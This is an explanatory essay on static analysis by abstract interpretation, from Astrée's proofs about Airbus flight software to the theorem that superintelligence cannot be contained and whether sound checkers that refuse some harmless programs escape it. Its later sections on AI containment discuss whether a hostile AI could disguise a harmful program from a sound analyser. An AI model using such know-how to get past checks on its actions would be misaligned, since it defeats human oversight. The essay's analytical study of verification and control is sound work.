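Intervals and congruences describe each variable separately, so they do not record how variables depend on each other. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], because it treats the two appearances of x as if they could have different values. It gives the same range when a program copies x into z and later computes x − z.

The octagon domain keeps some of these relations. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* defines a description as a collection of constraints of the form ±X ± Y ≤ c, where X and Y are any two program variables and c is a constant that the analyser finds. With two variables, such constraints enclose a shape with at most eight sides, which gives the domain its name. After the program copies x into z, the analyser stores x − z ≤ 0 and z − x ≤ 0, which together imply that x and z are equal.

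Proving a bound on even one variable sometimes requires a relation between variables. In Miné's example, X starts at 10 and Y at 0. While X ≥ 0, a loop subtracts 1 from X and, at random, either adds 1 to Y or leaves it alone. The loop runs eleven times, so Y can't exceed 11. An interval analysis misses this bound. Y keeps growing and no test limits it, so widening raises its upper bound to infinity and narrowing can't lower it. An octagon analysis finds that X + Y ≤ 10 at every loop test, because each iteration lowers X by 1 and raises Y by at most 1. When the loop ends, X is −1, so Y ≤ 11.

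The older polyhedra domain allows linear inequalities among any number of variables. Because it can store R ≥ B, Miné uses it to recover the missing fact about the division function, that R is never negative.

This extra precision takes a lot of time and memory. Miné reports that the resources polyhedra need grow exponentially in practice and can grow unpredictably. An octagon needs memory proportional to the square of the number of variables, and each operation takes time proportional to the cube in the worst case. Ten times as many variables therefore need about a hundred times the memory and up to a thousand times the time per operation. Relating every pair of variables in a large program would still take too much time and memory, so Astrée applies octagons only to small groups of variables.

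### The bargain with undecidability

Miné reports the Cousots' classification of verification methods by what each gives up because of undecidability. Users of proof assistants give up full automation and guide the proof themselves. Model checking restricts the problem, typically to a finite model of the program or to a limited part of each run. Static analysis by abstract interpretation gives up completeness, which means the analyser raises some false alarms, but it always finishes and never misses an error of the kind it checks for.

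The halting problem doesn't prevent such an analyser from finishing. Given the earlier program that simulates another program and divides by zero if the simulation finishes, the analyser stops and raises an alarm, unless its descriptions happen to show that the simulation never ends. Bertrane and colleagues write that their tools "will fail on infinitely many programs". The tools also succeed on infinitely many, and the designer's job is to make sure these include the programs people want to verify.

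An alarm doesn't show whether the error can actually happen, but an analyser can sometimes settle this by working backwards. In an example from Miné, a program reads an x between −10 and 10, treats x = 0 as a special case, and otherwise divides x by its absolute value. The division is safe, but an interval can't exclude 0 from the middle of [−10, 10], so the analyser raises an alarm. It then assumes the divisor was 0 and traces back through the program. For the divisor to be 0, x would have to be 0 just after the test that sent x = 0 elsewhere. No run can do that, so the alarm was false.

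Removing other false alarms requires a new domain, as the loop above required congruences, and no algorithm can reliably supply one. Bertrane and colleagues explain that for any property that holds, there is a coarsest abstraction precise enough to prove it, but this abstraction is uncomputable, even for a single given program. People therefore have to invent domains and efficient ways to compute on them.

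Whether this approach is worthwhile depends on how many alarms it raises. In *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2007) puts the share of automatic proofs that fail at 5 to 15%. He responds by giving up on a verifier for all programs and fitting the domains to the calculations found in one family of programs.

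## What was proved about Airbus flight software, and how were the false alarms removed?

Cousot's team tailored their analyser, Astrée, to Airbus flight-control software. According to *ASTRÉE*, lecture slides by team member Mauborgne, in 2001 Airbus was planning a larger aeroplane with far more software, and the cost of testing it was a concern. Work on Astrée began that November at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris.

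Flight control programs of this kind set up their variables and then enter a loop that runs for the whole flight. On each pass, the program reads the sensors, computes new commands, sends them to the actuators and waits for the next clock tick, typically 10 milliseconds later. Bertrane and colleagues report that a typical program has between 100,000 and a million lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. Another program generates most of that code from a higher-level description of the control system, so the same few hand-written building blocks recur throughout.

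### Run-time errors and the loss of Ariane 5

Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, accessing an array out of bounds, using an invalid memory address, or producing a number too large for its type. These are errors whatever the program is for, so nobody has to write a specification first. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) points out that a tool can extract the conditions to check from the source code. For example, wherever the code divides, the divisor must not be zero. Users can also add their own conditions.

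An error of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of some 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software failed to convert a 64-bit floating-point number, the "horizontal bias", into a 16-bit integer because the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the integer could hold.

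The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. This rule was meant for random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. But the backup ran identical software, so both units shut down even though their hardware was working properly. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It was left over from Ariane 4, which had needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown.

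Engineers had looked for errors like this one. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor within its 80% workload limit, and because they reasoned that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

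### The A340 and A380 programs

The Astrée team began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back through the code to find what the analysis had missed. Sometimes an existing domain could express the missing fact, but an operation or a widening was too coarse to derive it. Otherwise they had to design a new domain. Blanchet and colleagues report that a single improvement typically removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because the same cause occurred in many places.

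Digital filters needed a new domain. A digital filter processes a signal by combining recent inputs with its own previous outputs. In an example from École Normale Supérieure, the new output is

P = 0.5X − 0.7E₀ + 0.4E₁ + 1.5S₀ − 0.7S₁

where X is the new input, E₀ and E₁ are the two inputs before it, and S₀ and S₁ are the last two outputs. Suppose an interval analysis has found that earlier outputs lie between −M and M. It must then allow for S₀ = M and S₁ = −M, which makes the last two terms add up to 2.2M. The bound more than doubles on each pass, widening sends it to infinity, and the analyser warns of an overflow that never happens.

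The invariant that intervals miss is quadratic. Consider the quantity

Q = S₀² − 1.5S₀S₁ + 0.7S₁²

If we ignore the inputs, the next pair of outputs is 1.5S₀ − 0.7S₁ and S₀. Substituting this pair into the formula for Q gives exactly 0.7Q, so each pass shrinks Q by 30%. The inputs are bounded, so they can raise Q only by a limited amount. For a large enough limit k, outputs that start inside the filled ellipse Q ≤ k therefore stay inside it. Jérôme Feret designed a domain of such ellipses for Astrée, as Miné and Delmas (2015) recount in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*. In the example, Astrée finds that P stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05, even allowing for rounding errors.

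In November 2003, the analyser Astrée proved that a 132,000-line Airbus A340 program was free of run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes and 300 megabytes of memory on an ordinary PC, and produced no alarms. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) describes Astrée as the first analyser to prove automatically that real industrial programs of this size contain no run-time errors. *Astrée* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010) reports that the first run on an avionics program, also 132,000 lines long, gave 1,200 false alarms, and that adapting the analyser cut these to 11.

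In January 2004, the team began extending Astrée to the flight control software of the A380. Airbus was using the tool on it by the end of that year, a few months before the aircraft's first flight on 27 April 2005. According to Bertrane and colleagues, the first family of programs had taken three years. The second was more complex but easier, because the team could reuse many of the domains. Across the two families, an analysis took 2 to 53 hours, depending on the program's size, and the team reached its goal of zero false alarms.

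### From 467 alarms to none

*Astrée*, a 2007 paper by the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris, gives the fullest account of how engineers remove false alarms. The program they checked had about 200,000 lines and over 10,000 global variables, and each complete analysis took about six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms.

The engineers had to account for every alarm, partly because a real error can hide another. Suppose an array has four entries and a program writes to entry i, where i can be anything from 0 to 10. On the next line, the program divides by x. Writing outside the array could overwrite x with zero. But nobody can predict what a C program will do after such a write, so Astrée raises an alarm there and continues only with the runs in which i is between 0 and 3. An engineer who dismissed that alarm would get no warning about the possible division by zero.

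Three of the 467 alarms warned of a possible overflow in one line of code, inside a building block called SYNC. The engineers traced the computed ranges backwards and found that the analysis was overestimating them. According to the analysis, a value between about −5,000 and 6,700 entering one copy of SYNC could come out anywhere between −1 million and 1.4 million. After a second copy, the computed range covered every number a 32-bit floating-point variable can hold, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

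The engineers could not fix this with any available setting, so they isolated SYNC in a small test program. From this program, the Astrée team found that the analyser was widening too often, and they added an option to widen less frequently. This gives a bound more chances to settle before widening loosens it. Halving the frequency of widening removed all the alarms related to SYNC, leaving 327 alarms.

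Many of the false alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and interpolates between them. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, C[r + 1] − C[r]. In the table the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the divisor can't be zero. Astrée couldn't establish this because it analysed all values of r together.

Suppose, for illustration, that the table contains 0, 10, 25 and 45:

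| | C[r] | C[r + 1] | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| r = 1 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| r = 2 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| All values of r together | [0, 25] | [10, 45] | [−15, 45] |

The engineers inserted a directive that makes Astrée analyse this stretch of code separately for each value of r and then merge the results. This can't make Astrée miss an error, because the separate cases still cover every value of r. The directive removed the alarms in the interpolation function and many others further on that depended on its results, leaving eleven.

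At least two of the 11 alarms were real. One concerned code that reads two hardware registers. If either contains a number below 25, the program uses a default value. Otherwise it divides 460,800 by their sum. Astrée warned that the sum could be zero, even though the check seems to guarantee that it is at least 50.

The program declares the registers volatile, which in C means that something outside the program may change them at any time. The code reads each register once for the test and again for the division, so both could hold large numbers during the test and drop to zero before the division. Delmas and Souyris write that this is "obviously not a false alarm", although they don't discuss how likely the hardware is to behave this way. A programmer could remove the danger by copying each register into an ordinary variable and using the copies in both places. Testers would have trouble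 finding such an error, because it occurs only if the registers change in the brief time between the two reads.

*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas), an account of the same analysis, describes the other genuine alarm. The program adds two constants to get 3,090,427,953 and stores the result in a signed 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard leaves the result up to each compiler. The engineers suggest writing one of the constants differently.

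Delmas and Souyris report that an industrial user who was not an expert in static analysis reduced the number of alarms to zero. In their other paper, they say that the number of *false* alarms reached zero. Neither paper describes how the count went from 11 to zero, but removing a genuine alarm requires either correcting the code or declaring an assumption that excludes the error.

### What the proof assumes

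The final proof depends on several facts that Astrée doesn't check:

- **Input ranges.** The engineers declared a minimum and maximum for every volatile input.
- **The length of a run.** They set a limit of 3,600,000 passes through the main loop, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds per pass. The limit matters because rounding errors and counters can build up over time.
- **External functions.** They wrote short models of functions whose code Astrée couldn't read, such as sine and cosine. They also rewrote some assembly-language functions in C and removed others.
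- **The machine.** Users describe the processor and compiler to Astrée, including the size of each type of number.

Astrée also doesn't support recursion (functions that call themselves) or dynamic memory allocation (requests for more memory during a run). Programmers of embedded systems usually avoid both to keep a strict limit on memory use.

Bertrane and colleagues warn users to review their assumptions very carefully, because Astrée does not check them. For example, a sound analyser would have warned about the conversion in Ariane 5's software if its users had declared a realistic range for the rocket's horizontal bias. With a range based on Ariane 4, it would have accepted the program, and the rocket would still have exploded. It is safer to declare every value that the hardware register can hold. Bertrane and colleagues recommend designing programs to cope with any of these values anyway,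 since sensors fail.

Some of Astrée's omissions make the proof cover more situations than real flights can produce. Its analysis is "open-loop", meaning that it leaves out how the aircraft responds to the program's commands. The analysis lets each sensor jump to any value in its range on every pass, which no real sensor would do.

Because the analysis leaves out the aircraft, it also can't show that the control laws are right. That would require a model of the aircraft and a statement of how it ought to fly. A program that moved the elevators the wrong way could pass without an alarm. According to Souyris and Delmas, Airbus uses other tools to check whether the program always finishes before the next clock tick, how much memory it needs, and how far rounding errors can distort its results.

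Astrée analyses C code, but the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. A faulty compiler could introduce an error that is not in the C code. To prevent this, Airbus has experimented with CompCert, a compiler whose developers have proved that it preserves a program's behaviour.

### Specialising in one family of programs

Bertrane and colleagues say that Astrée can analyse many programs but can't analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. Its analysis of those programs is still sound, but it may raise too many alarms to be useful. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines produced false alarms, reviewing them by hand would take several person-years.

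Adapting Astrée to a new kind of program therefore takes some research. Between 2006 and 2008, the team adapted it to software for the European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo spacecraft. The software used quaternions, groups of four numbers that represent orientation in space, and the team had to design a domain for them. Astrée then analysed a 14,000-line C version of the software in under an hour without a false alarm. The version on the spacecraft was written in Ada.

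Delmas and Souyris also ran Astrée on a program that converts data from one format to another, a task on the edge of the tool's speciality. The program takes a starting position and a length from one table, then reads that many entries from a second table. Astrée computed that the starting position could be as high as 1,117 and the length as high as 342, so it raised an alarm that the program might read entry 1,458, when the last meaningful entry is 1,118. The alarm was false because high starting positions never occur with such long lengths. The engineers configured Astrée to treat each row of the first table separately, but the alarm disappeared only after the tool's makers had also improved how the interval and octagon domains share information.

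They warn that any change to a program can make the analysis too imprecise again, and that the supplier may then have to improve the tool. They conclude that a customer needs a close relationship with the supplier and has to disclose a good deal about its software. Kästner and colleagues are more optimistic and write that users rarely have to change Astrée's settings as a program evolves, but they give no figures, and several of them work for AbsInt, which sells Astrée. Both accounts can be true if most changes reuse familiar building blocks and only a few introduce new patterns.

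The analyser remains sound when the program changes, but engineers have to run it again. If the changed program is correct, the worst result is new false alarms.

### Concurrent avionics software

Concurrent software has been much harder to analyse. It consists of several threads, which are sequences of instructions that share memory and take turns on the processor. One thread can interrupt another at almost any point, so the instructions can run in an enormous number of orders.

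AstréeA, an extension of Astrée, covers all these orders without listing them. It first analyses each thread as if the thread ran alone, and records which values it may write to each shared variable. This round alone would be unsound because it ignores what other threads write. AstréeA therefore analyses every thread again, allowing for the values that other threads may have written. This can reveal further values, so AstréeA repeats the process, with widening, until no new values appear.

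Airbus supplied an application that collects data from around the aircraft and displays it in the cockpit. *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, a project summary from the French research funding agency ANR, gives the application's size as 1.6 million lines and the project's goal as zero false alarms. In 2010, Bertrane and colleagues reported about 12,000 alarms in their first analysis of an application of that size. Miné and Delmas give later results for what appears to be the same application and for two versions of a similar one from another aircraft.

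| Program | Lines of C | Threads | Analysis time | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main application, 2010 | 1.6 million | 15 | 50 hours | about 12,000 |
| Main application, 2015 | 2.1 million | 15 | 24 hours | 1,095 |
| Second application, earlier version | 1.9 million | 11 | 154 hours | 8,573 |
| Second application, later version | about 2.1 million | 11 | 160 hours | 10,735 |

As before, the team reduced the alarms by finding which facts the analysis was missing. One piece of code measures elapsed time by subtracting an earlier clock reading from the current one. To show that this is safe, AstréeA must establish that other threads only move the clock forwards, so the team added a domain that records which variables the program only increases. Miné explains in *AstréeA* that the analysis can also use the behaviour of the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which thread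 runs. On these aircraft, the scheduler uses a single processor core and always runs the ready thread with the highest priority. The applications rely on this to work correctly.

There is no proof that the main application is free of run-time errors, since any of the 1,095 remaining alarms might be genuine. Miné and Delmas set a more modest target for such software of one alarm per 500 lines of hand-written code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code. Their figures for the main application come to roughly one per 125 lines and one per 5,000 lines, respectively.

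The second application supports the warning about program changes. Its later version was around 10% longer but produced 25% more alarms. Some of the increase may be due to the engineer who analysed the later version, who had never used AstréeA before.

Airbus avoids these difficulties in its most critical software. Miné and Delmas explain that Airbus runs flight control programs on dedicated computers with simple, deterministic designs, partly to make verification easier. The programs have no operating system, and their designers fix the order of all the tasks in advance. Stuart Russell had this choice in mind when he said that engineers don't have to control an arbitrary machine. The cockpit application is less critical, and for such software Airbus accepts a more complex design in return for more features and lower cost and weight.

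### What certification allows

Airliner software must meet the international standard DO-178, which assigns it a level from A, the most critical, to E. Checking that software meets its requirements accounts for more than half the cost of developing it, according to Miné and Delmas. Revision B mentioned formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) as an alternative to testing and review but gave no guidance on using them, so companies working under it couldn't rely on them for certification.

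Revision C, which has applied to new software since 2014, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which recognises abstract interpretation, model checking and deductive proof. An applicant has to justify that the method is sound. False alarms are allowed, but someone has to show by other means that each one is false.

Under DO-333, a proof can replace some reviews of source code. It can also replace some tests, including tests for arithmetic overflow and array errors, if the applicant shows that what holds for the source code also holds for the machine code.

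By 2015, Airbus was using abstract interpretation for certification credit on questions such as running time and memory use, meaning that the results counted towards meeting the standard. It also used Astrée on level A programs of up to 650,000 lines, but only as an additional check before certification. It planned to claim credit for Astrée as well, which would require a separate process to show that the tool could be trusted.

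The German company AbsInt has developed and sold Astrée since 2009. By 2017, the commercial version could also analyse concurrent programs, including software for cars.

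## Does undecidability rule out a checker that errs only by refusing?

The function Control in the containment theorem allows a program to run if and only if the run is harmless. Astrée, which checks for run-time errors, passes only programs that have none, but it also raises alarms about some error-free programs. Letting Control refuse some harmless programs in the same way shows how much of the theorem depends on requiring it to allow them all.

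### Allowing only what has a proof

Let C be a sound checker for harm, and let CautiousControl(R, D) allow program R to run on input D only if C accepts the pair. C may refuse harmless runs, but it never accepts a harmful one, so CautiousControl never allows a harmful run.

Such checkers exist. The simplest one refuses everything. A slightly better one is possible if HarmHumans() is the only operation that can harm anyone and programs can't load further code while they run. It searches the text of R for HarmHumans() and accepts R if the call isn't there. This checker is sound, always finishes and accepts infinitely many programs. It refuses HaltHarm whatever machine T is inside, because the text of HaltHarm contains HarmHumans().

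The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't work against C. Suppose we run C on HaltHarm with a machine T and an input I. If C accepts, T must run forever on I, since otherwise HaltHarm would do harm. If C refuses, T may or may not halt. A solution to the halting problem has to determine correctly whether T halts for every T and I. C settles this only when it accepts, so its existence doesn't contradict the undecidability of the halting problem.

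CautiousControl assumes that blocking a program is harmless. That is reasonable for a machine nobody has released yet, but would be false for an autopilot in mid-flight.

Undecidability therefore leaves room for sound checkers, but their practical value depends on how many safe programs they accept. A checker that searches for one forbidden word is too crude for most purposes, since it rejects useful programs that contain a dangerous operation but never reach it. Abstract interpretation was designed to prove that execution never reaches a given line.

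### Running an analyser on HaltHarm

An analyser that knows T and I can write T's code in place of the first line of HaltHarm, and then try to prove that execution never gets to the second. Here is a simple case, in which x is an integer of unlimited size:

```
x = 0;
while (x != 101) x = x + 3;
HarmHumans();
```

x goes from 99 to 102 and keeps growing, so the loop never ends and the program is harmless. An interval analysis can't show this. At the loop test it computes [0, ∞), the tightest interval containing all of x's values. That interval includes 101, so the analysis can't rule out that the loop ends, and the checker refuses the program.

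With the domain that records multiples, the analyser finds that x is always a multiple of 3. The loop ends only if x is 101, which is not a multiple of 3, so execution never reaches HarmHumans() and the checker accepts the program. This correctly settles one instance of the halting problem. If we change 101 to 102, the loop ends after 34 passes and the program does harm. The checker then refuses the program, because 102 is a multiple of 3.

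This result depends on the assumption that integers are unlimited. On a machine with unsigned 32-bit numbers, x would wrap round to near zero after 4,294,967,295 and would no longer be a multiple of 3. It would reach 101 after about 1.4 billion passes. A checker that was sound for unlimited integers would be wrong about this machine, just as an analysis of Ariane 5 that used Ariane 4's input ranges would have been wrong.

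Now let T be Antihydra, a Turing machine with six states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, a page kept by the people who study such machines, gives a short program that ends exactly when the machine halts. With the harmful line added, it looks like this:

```
h = 8; c = 0;
while (c != -1) {
    if (h is even) c = c + 2; else c = c - 1;
    h = h + h/2;     (dropping any fraction)
}
HarmHumans();
```

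In the first six passes h is 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, and after them c is 9. The loop ends only if, at some point, h has been odd more than twice as often as even. Nobody knows whether that ever happens, and the page still listed the question as unsolved at the end of October 2026.

Intervals can't rule out −1, because c may decrease on any pass, and the multiples domain finds no pattern in c. So the checker refuses, almost certainly unnecessarily. People have simulated 2³⁸ passes, about 275 billion, by which time c was above 137 billion and would have had to fall all the way back to reach −1. If h were odd or even at random, like fair coin flips, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000.

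A checker that accepted on those odds would no longer be sound. The values of h are not random. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100% chance of halting to a machine that has been proved never to halt. A model could presumably be just as wrong in the other direction.

### Harmless programs that a sound checker must refuse

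No amount of work on the domains will produce a sound checker that accepts every harmless program. Given any sound checker C, we can write down a harmless program that C refuses. Let P be a program that receives a program text p and does the following:

1. Run C on the question of whether program p is harmless when it receives its own text as input.
2. If C accepts, call HarmHumans(). Otherwise, stop.

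Now run P on its own text. If C accepted this run, P would do harm, and C would have accepted a harmful run, which a sound checker never does. So C doesn't accept it, and P stops without harming anyone. (If C never finishes on this question, P waits forever, which is also harmless.)

Logicians call a set productive if an algorithm can take any program that lists only members of the set and produce a member that the program fails to list. The harmless pairs of program and input form a productive set, and the construction of P is such an algorithm. Anyone who trusts C can see that P is harmless and add it to the pairs that C accepts. But the enlarged checker is a new program, so it has its own P. The checker can be enlarged this way forever, and each version still refuses infinitely many harmless programs.

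P is an odd program, though, because it contains a complete copy of the checker and does harm exactly when the checker approves P. The theorem guarantees that a sound checker refuses programs like P, but it doesn't show that the checker must refuse any of the programs a person would want to run.

Some unavoidable refusals involve more natural programs. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state Turing machine that works through the proofs of ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't prove that this machine runs forever, unless ZF is contradictory. A checker that accepts only programs it can prove safe in ZF must therefore refuse HaltHarm with this machine as T, although most mathematicians are confident that it is harmless. Even ZFC, which is ZF with one more axiom, may be unable to prove that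 a much smaller machine runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research digest, reports that in September 2026 a pseudonymous researcher who had been using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model claimed to have found such a machine with 256 states. A computer-checked version of the argument was still in progress.

### Which programs an analyser handles exactly

Productive sets also turn up inside the theory of abstract interpretation. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, fix an abstract domain and look at the programs on which it loses nothing, so that the analysis gives the tightest description of the real outcome. They call the domain "complete" for those programs. Small changes to a program can make the difference:

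| Program | Real result | Best result with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| x = 9; while (x > 0) x = x − 1; | x = 0 | x = 0 |
| x = 9; while (x > 0) x = x − 2; | x = −1 | x in [−1, 0] |
| x = 9; y = 0; while (x > 0) { x = x − 1; y = y + 1; } | y = 9 | y in [0, ∞) |

In the second program, x takes the values 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. An interval containing these values also contains 0, which satisfies the exit test x ≤ 0. In the third program, intervals do not record the relation between x and y, but octagons do.

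Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that for every non-trivial domain, the programs it handles exactly form a productive set. The only trivial domains are the one that keeps all the information and the one that discards all of it. So no algorithm can list all and only the programs on which intervals, for example, are exact. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, show that the programs handled exactly still form a productive set when we consider only one set of starting values for each program, and that under mild conditions the programs handled inexactly do too.

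These theorems set a higher standard than verification needs, because an analysis can lose a lot of precision and still prove what the engineers want. With the interval [−1, 0] for the second program, an analyser can't prove that x ends at −1, but it can prove that x never ends up positive. Each computed range in the A340 proof only had to be tight enough to exclude an error.

More encouragingly, Carpenter and Giacobazzi also show that an algorithm can list a collection of programs that together compute everything the exactly handled programs compute, although the list leaves out many programs. This fits Airbus's finding that how a program is written can matter more to an analyser than what it does. The result doesn't provide a way to rewrite an arbitrary program, because the transformations behind the list may change a program's behaviour as well as its text.

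Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues prove in *Abstract Extensionality* (2020) that the programs on which a non-trivial domain is inexact form a Turing-complete class, meaning they can compute anything computable. They connect this with code obfuscation, the practice of rewriting software so that others can't work out what it does. A hostile AI could not use obfuscation to slip a harmful program past a sound analyser, because obfuscation makes the computed sets larger and larger sets lead to more alarms. The analyser is therefore more likely to refuse the disguised program than the plain one.

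A checker that errs only by refusing also causes problems for honest programmers. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (2022) describes how users react when an analysis succeeds or fails because of details that seem irrelevant. For example, a user may give the analyser more precise information about a program's inputs and find that it can no longer prove something it proved before. The analyser is still sound, but people may find it hard to work with.

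### The busy beaver comparison

When Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment to the busy beaver problem, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. That evidence is now out of date. In spring 2024, an online collaboration released a proof that every five-state machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps, a result the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove. The proof assistant Coq has checked the whole proof, and the paper by Blanchard and colleagues followed in 2025.

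The collaboration had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. It used programs it calls deciders, which always finish and return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Almost all of them are instances of abstract interpretation. To show that a machine never halts, a decider looks for the same kind of closed set as Astrée does, one that contains the start and that no step leaves. The set consists of configurations, each made up of the machine's state, head position and tape contents, and the machine must not halt in any of them. Most deciders describe the set with a finite automaton, a simple device that reads a tape and either accepts or rejects it.

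| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Detecting that the machine repeats itself, or halts early | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets found automatically | 6,011,719 |
| Closed sets found beforehand, then checked in Coq | 40 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |

Simple repetition, sometimes with the pattern shifted along the tape, accounts for about 95% of the machines that never halt. Closed sets account for nearly all the others. The 13 machines that needed individual proofs were much harder. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. Another, Skelet #17, needed its own paper, Xu (2024), *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, and almost 7,000 lines of Coq. The machine was on the 2003 list that Alfonseca and colleagues cited.

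Finding a busy beaver requires settling whether every machine halts, because any unsettled machine might be the champion. A sound checker can give up on the hard ones. If each of the 133,005,895 five-state machines that never halt were used as T in HaltHarm, a checker using the first two methods in the table would accept all but 77 of the resulting harmless programs. This result makes the checker look better than it is, because the collaboration chose the deciders' settings with these machines in mind, and the machines are tiny. Still, it shows that settling nearly every case can be much easier than settling all of them.

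The comparison keeps some force in the six-state case. Of about 33 billion machines to consider, 608 were still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The 2025 paper put the number at about 1,214, and AI systems have done a good part of the work of reducing it since. But the 608 include Antihydra and other machines that lead to similar problems in number theory. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, though they present this as continuing a tradition of such predictions.

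A larger program isn't necessarily harder to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if machines with a handful of states are this hard to analyse, a superintelligence with vastly more must be harder. But Antihydra's program fits in a table with twelve entries and nobody has been able to determine whether it halts, while Astrée verified an A340 program of 132,000 lines in 80 minutes. Radó's observation that the work must grow without limit applies to an algorithm that settles every machine of a given size, so it doesn't imply that each large program is hard to verify. It helped that people had written the A340 program to do a job they understood, in a style the analyser's designers could learn.

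The five-state proof also bears on Yampolskiy's regress, in which every checker needs another checker. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that by 25 July 2026, members of the community had translated the whole proof into Lean, a different proof assistant, with help from Anthropic's Claude. Two separately built checkers would now both have to miss an error, which reduces the remaining doubt but doesn't end the regress.

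### Particular programs and arbitrary programs

The best-known reply to the containment paper is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The paper points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and researchers have verified an entire operating system.

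Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection in their paper, arguing that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER replies that an AI could in principle be engineered not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle.

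CSER is right that a theorem about what no single method can do for all programs doesn't determine whether a given program can be proved safe. Its practical claim, that making a program unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort", is weaker. Nobody designed Antihydra; it turned up when people listed all the small machines and looked at the ones their deciders couldn't settle. It shows that intractable behaviour can arise without anyone intending it, although it isn't a proven case of unpredictability in principle, because someone may still settle it. People also want AI systems that will run code they are given, and an assistant that refused all unfamiliar programs would be much less useful to a programmer.

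The counter-argument by Alfonseca and colleagues has a larger gap. A machine can be able to run every program and still be easy to prove harmless. Compare HaltHarm with this:

```
result = run(T, I);
print(result);
```

If printing harms nobody, this program is harmless for every T and every I, and a checker can accept it without knowing anything about T. HaltHarm is hard to judge because it performs a harmful act when T finishes, so a checker has to look for that connection. A machine could satisfy Assumption 2 by containing both an interpreter for arbitrary programs and the operation HarmHumans(). A proof could still show that nothing in the interpreter can trigger the harmful operation. Isolating untrusted code in this way is a familiar engineering problem.

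The pessimists can fairly reply that this gives up something of value, because people want an AI mainly to act on what it computes, not just print results. Designers would have to show that each action is harmless whatever the computation returns, or have the system check the result before acting. If a hospital employee asked an assistant to run a program and then erase the patient records, the assistant would have to refuse unless it could prove that the program never finishes. That seems like the right outcome. We can't determine from the theorem or CSER's reply how many reasonable requests would also be refused. That would depend on the specification of harm, which nobody has written.

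### Does complexity make compliance unprovable?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) presents a newer impossibility argument directly against sound checkers. It considers single decisions by an AI system instead of whole programs. A string x records the input, the system's output and a formal policy, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy. A verifier certifies x by proving P(x) in some fixed, sound formal theory.

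The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that a much shorter program could use.

Hasan's theorem says that for all large enough n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof is short:

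1. Suppose the theory does prove such a statement, for a large n.
2. Write a program that goes through the theory's proofs one by one until it finds a proof of a statement of this form for that n, and then prints the x in it.
3. This program is short. It consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about 20 bits when n is a million.
4. So a program much shorter than n prints x, which contradicts K(x) > n. The theory is sound, so it can't have proved the statement.

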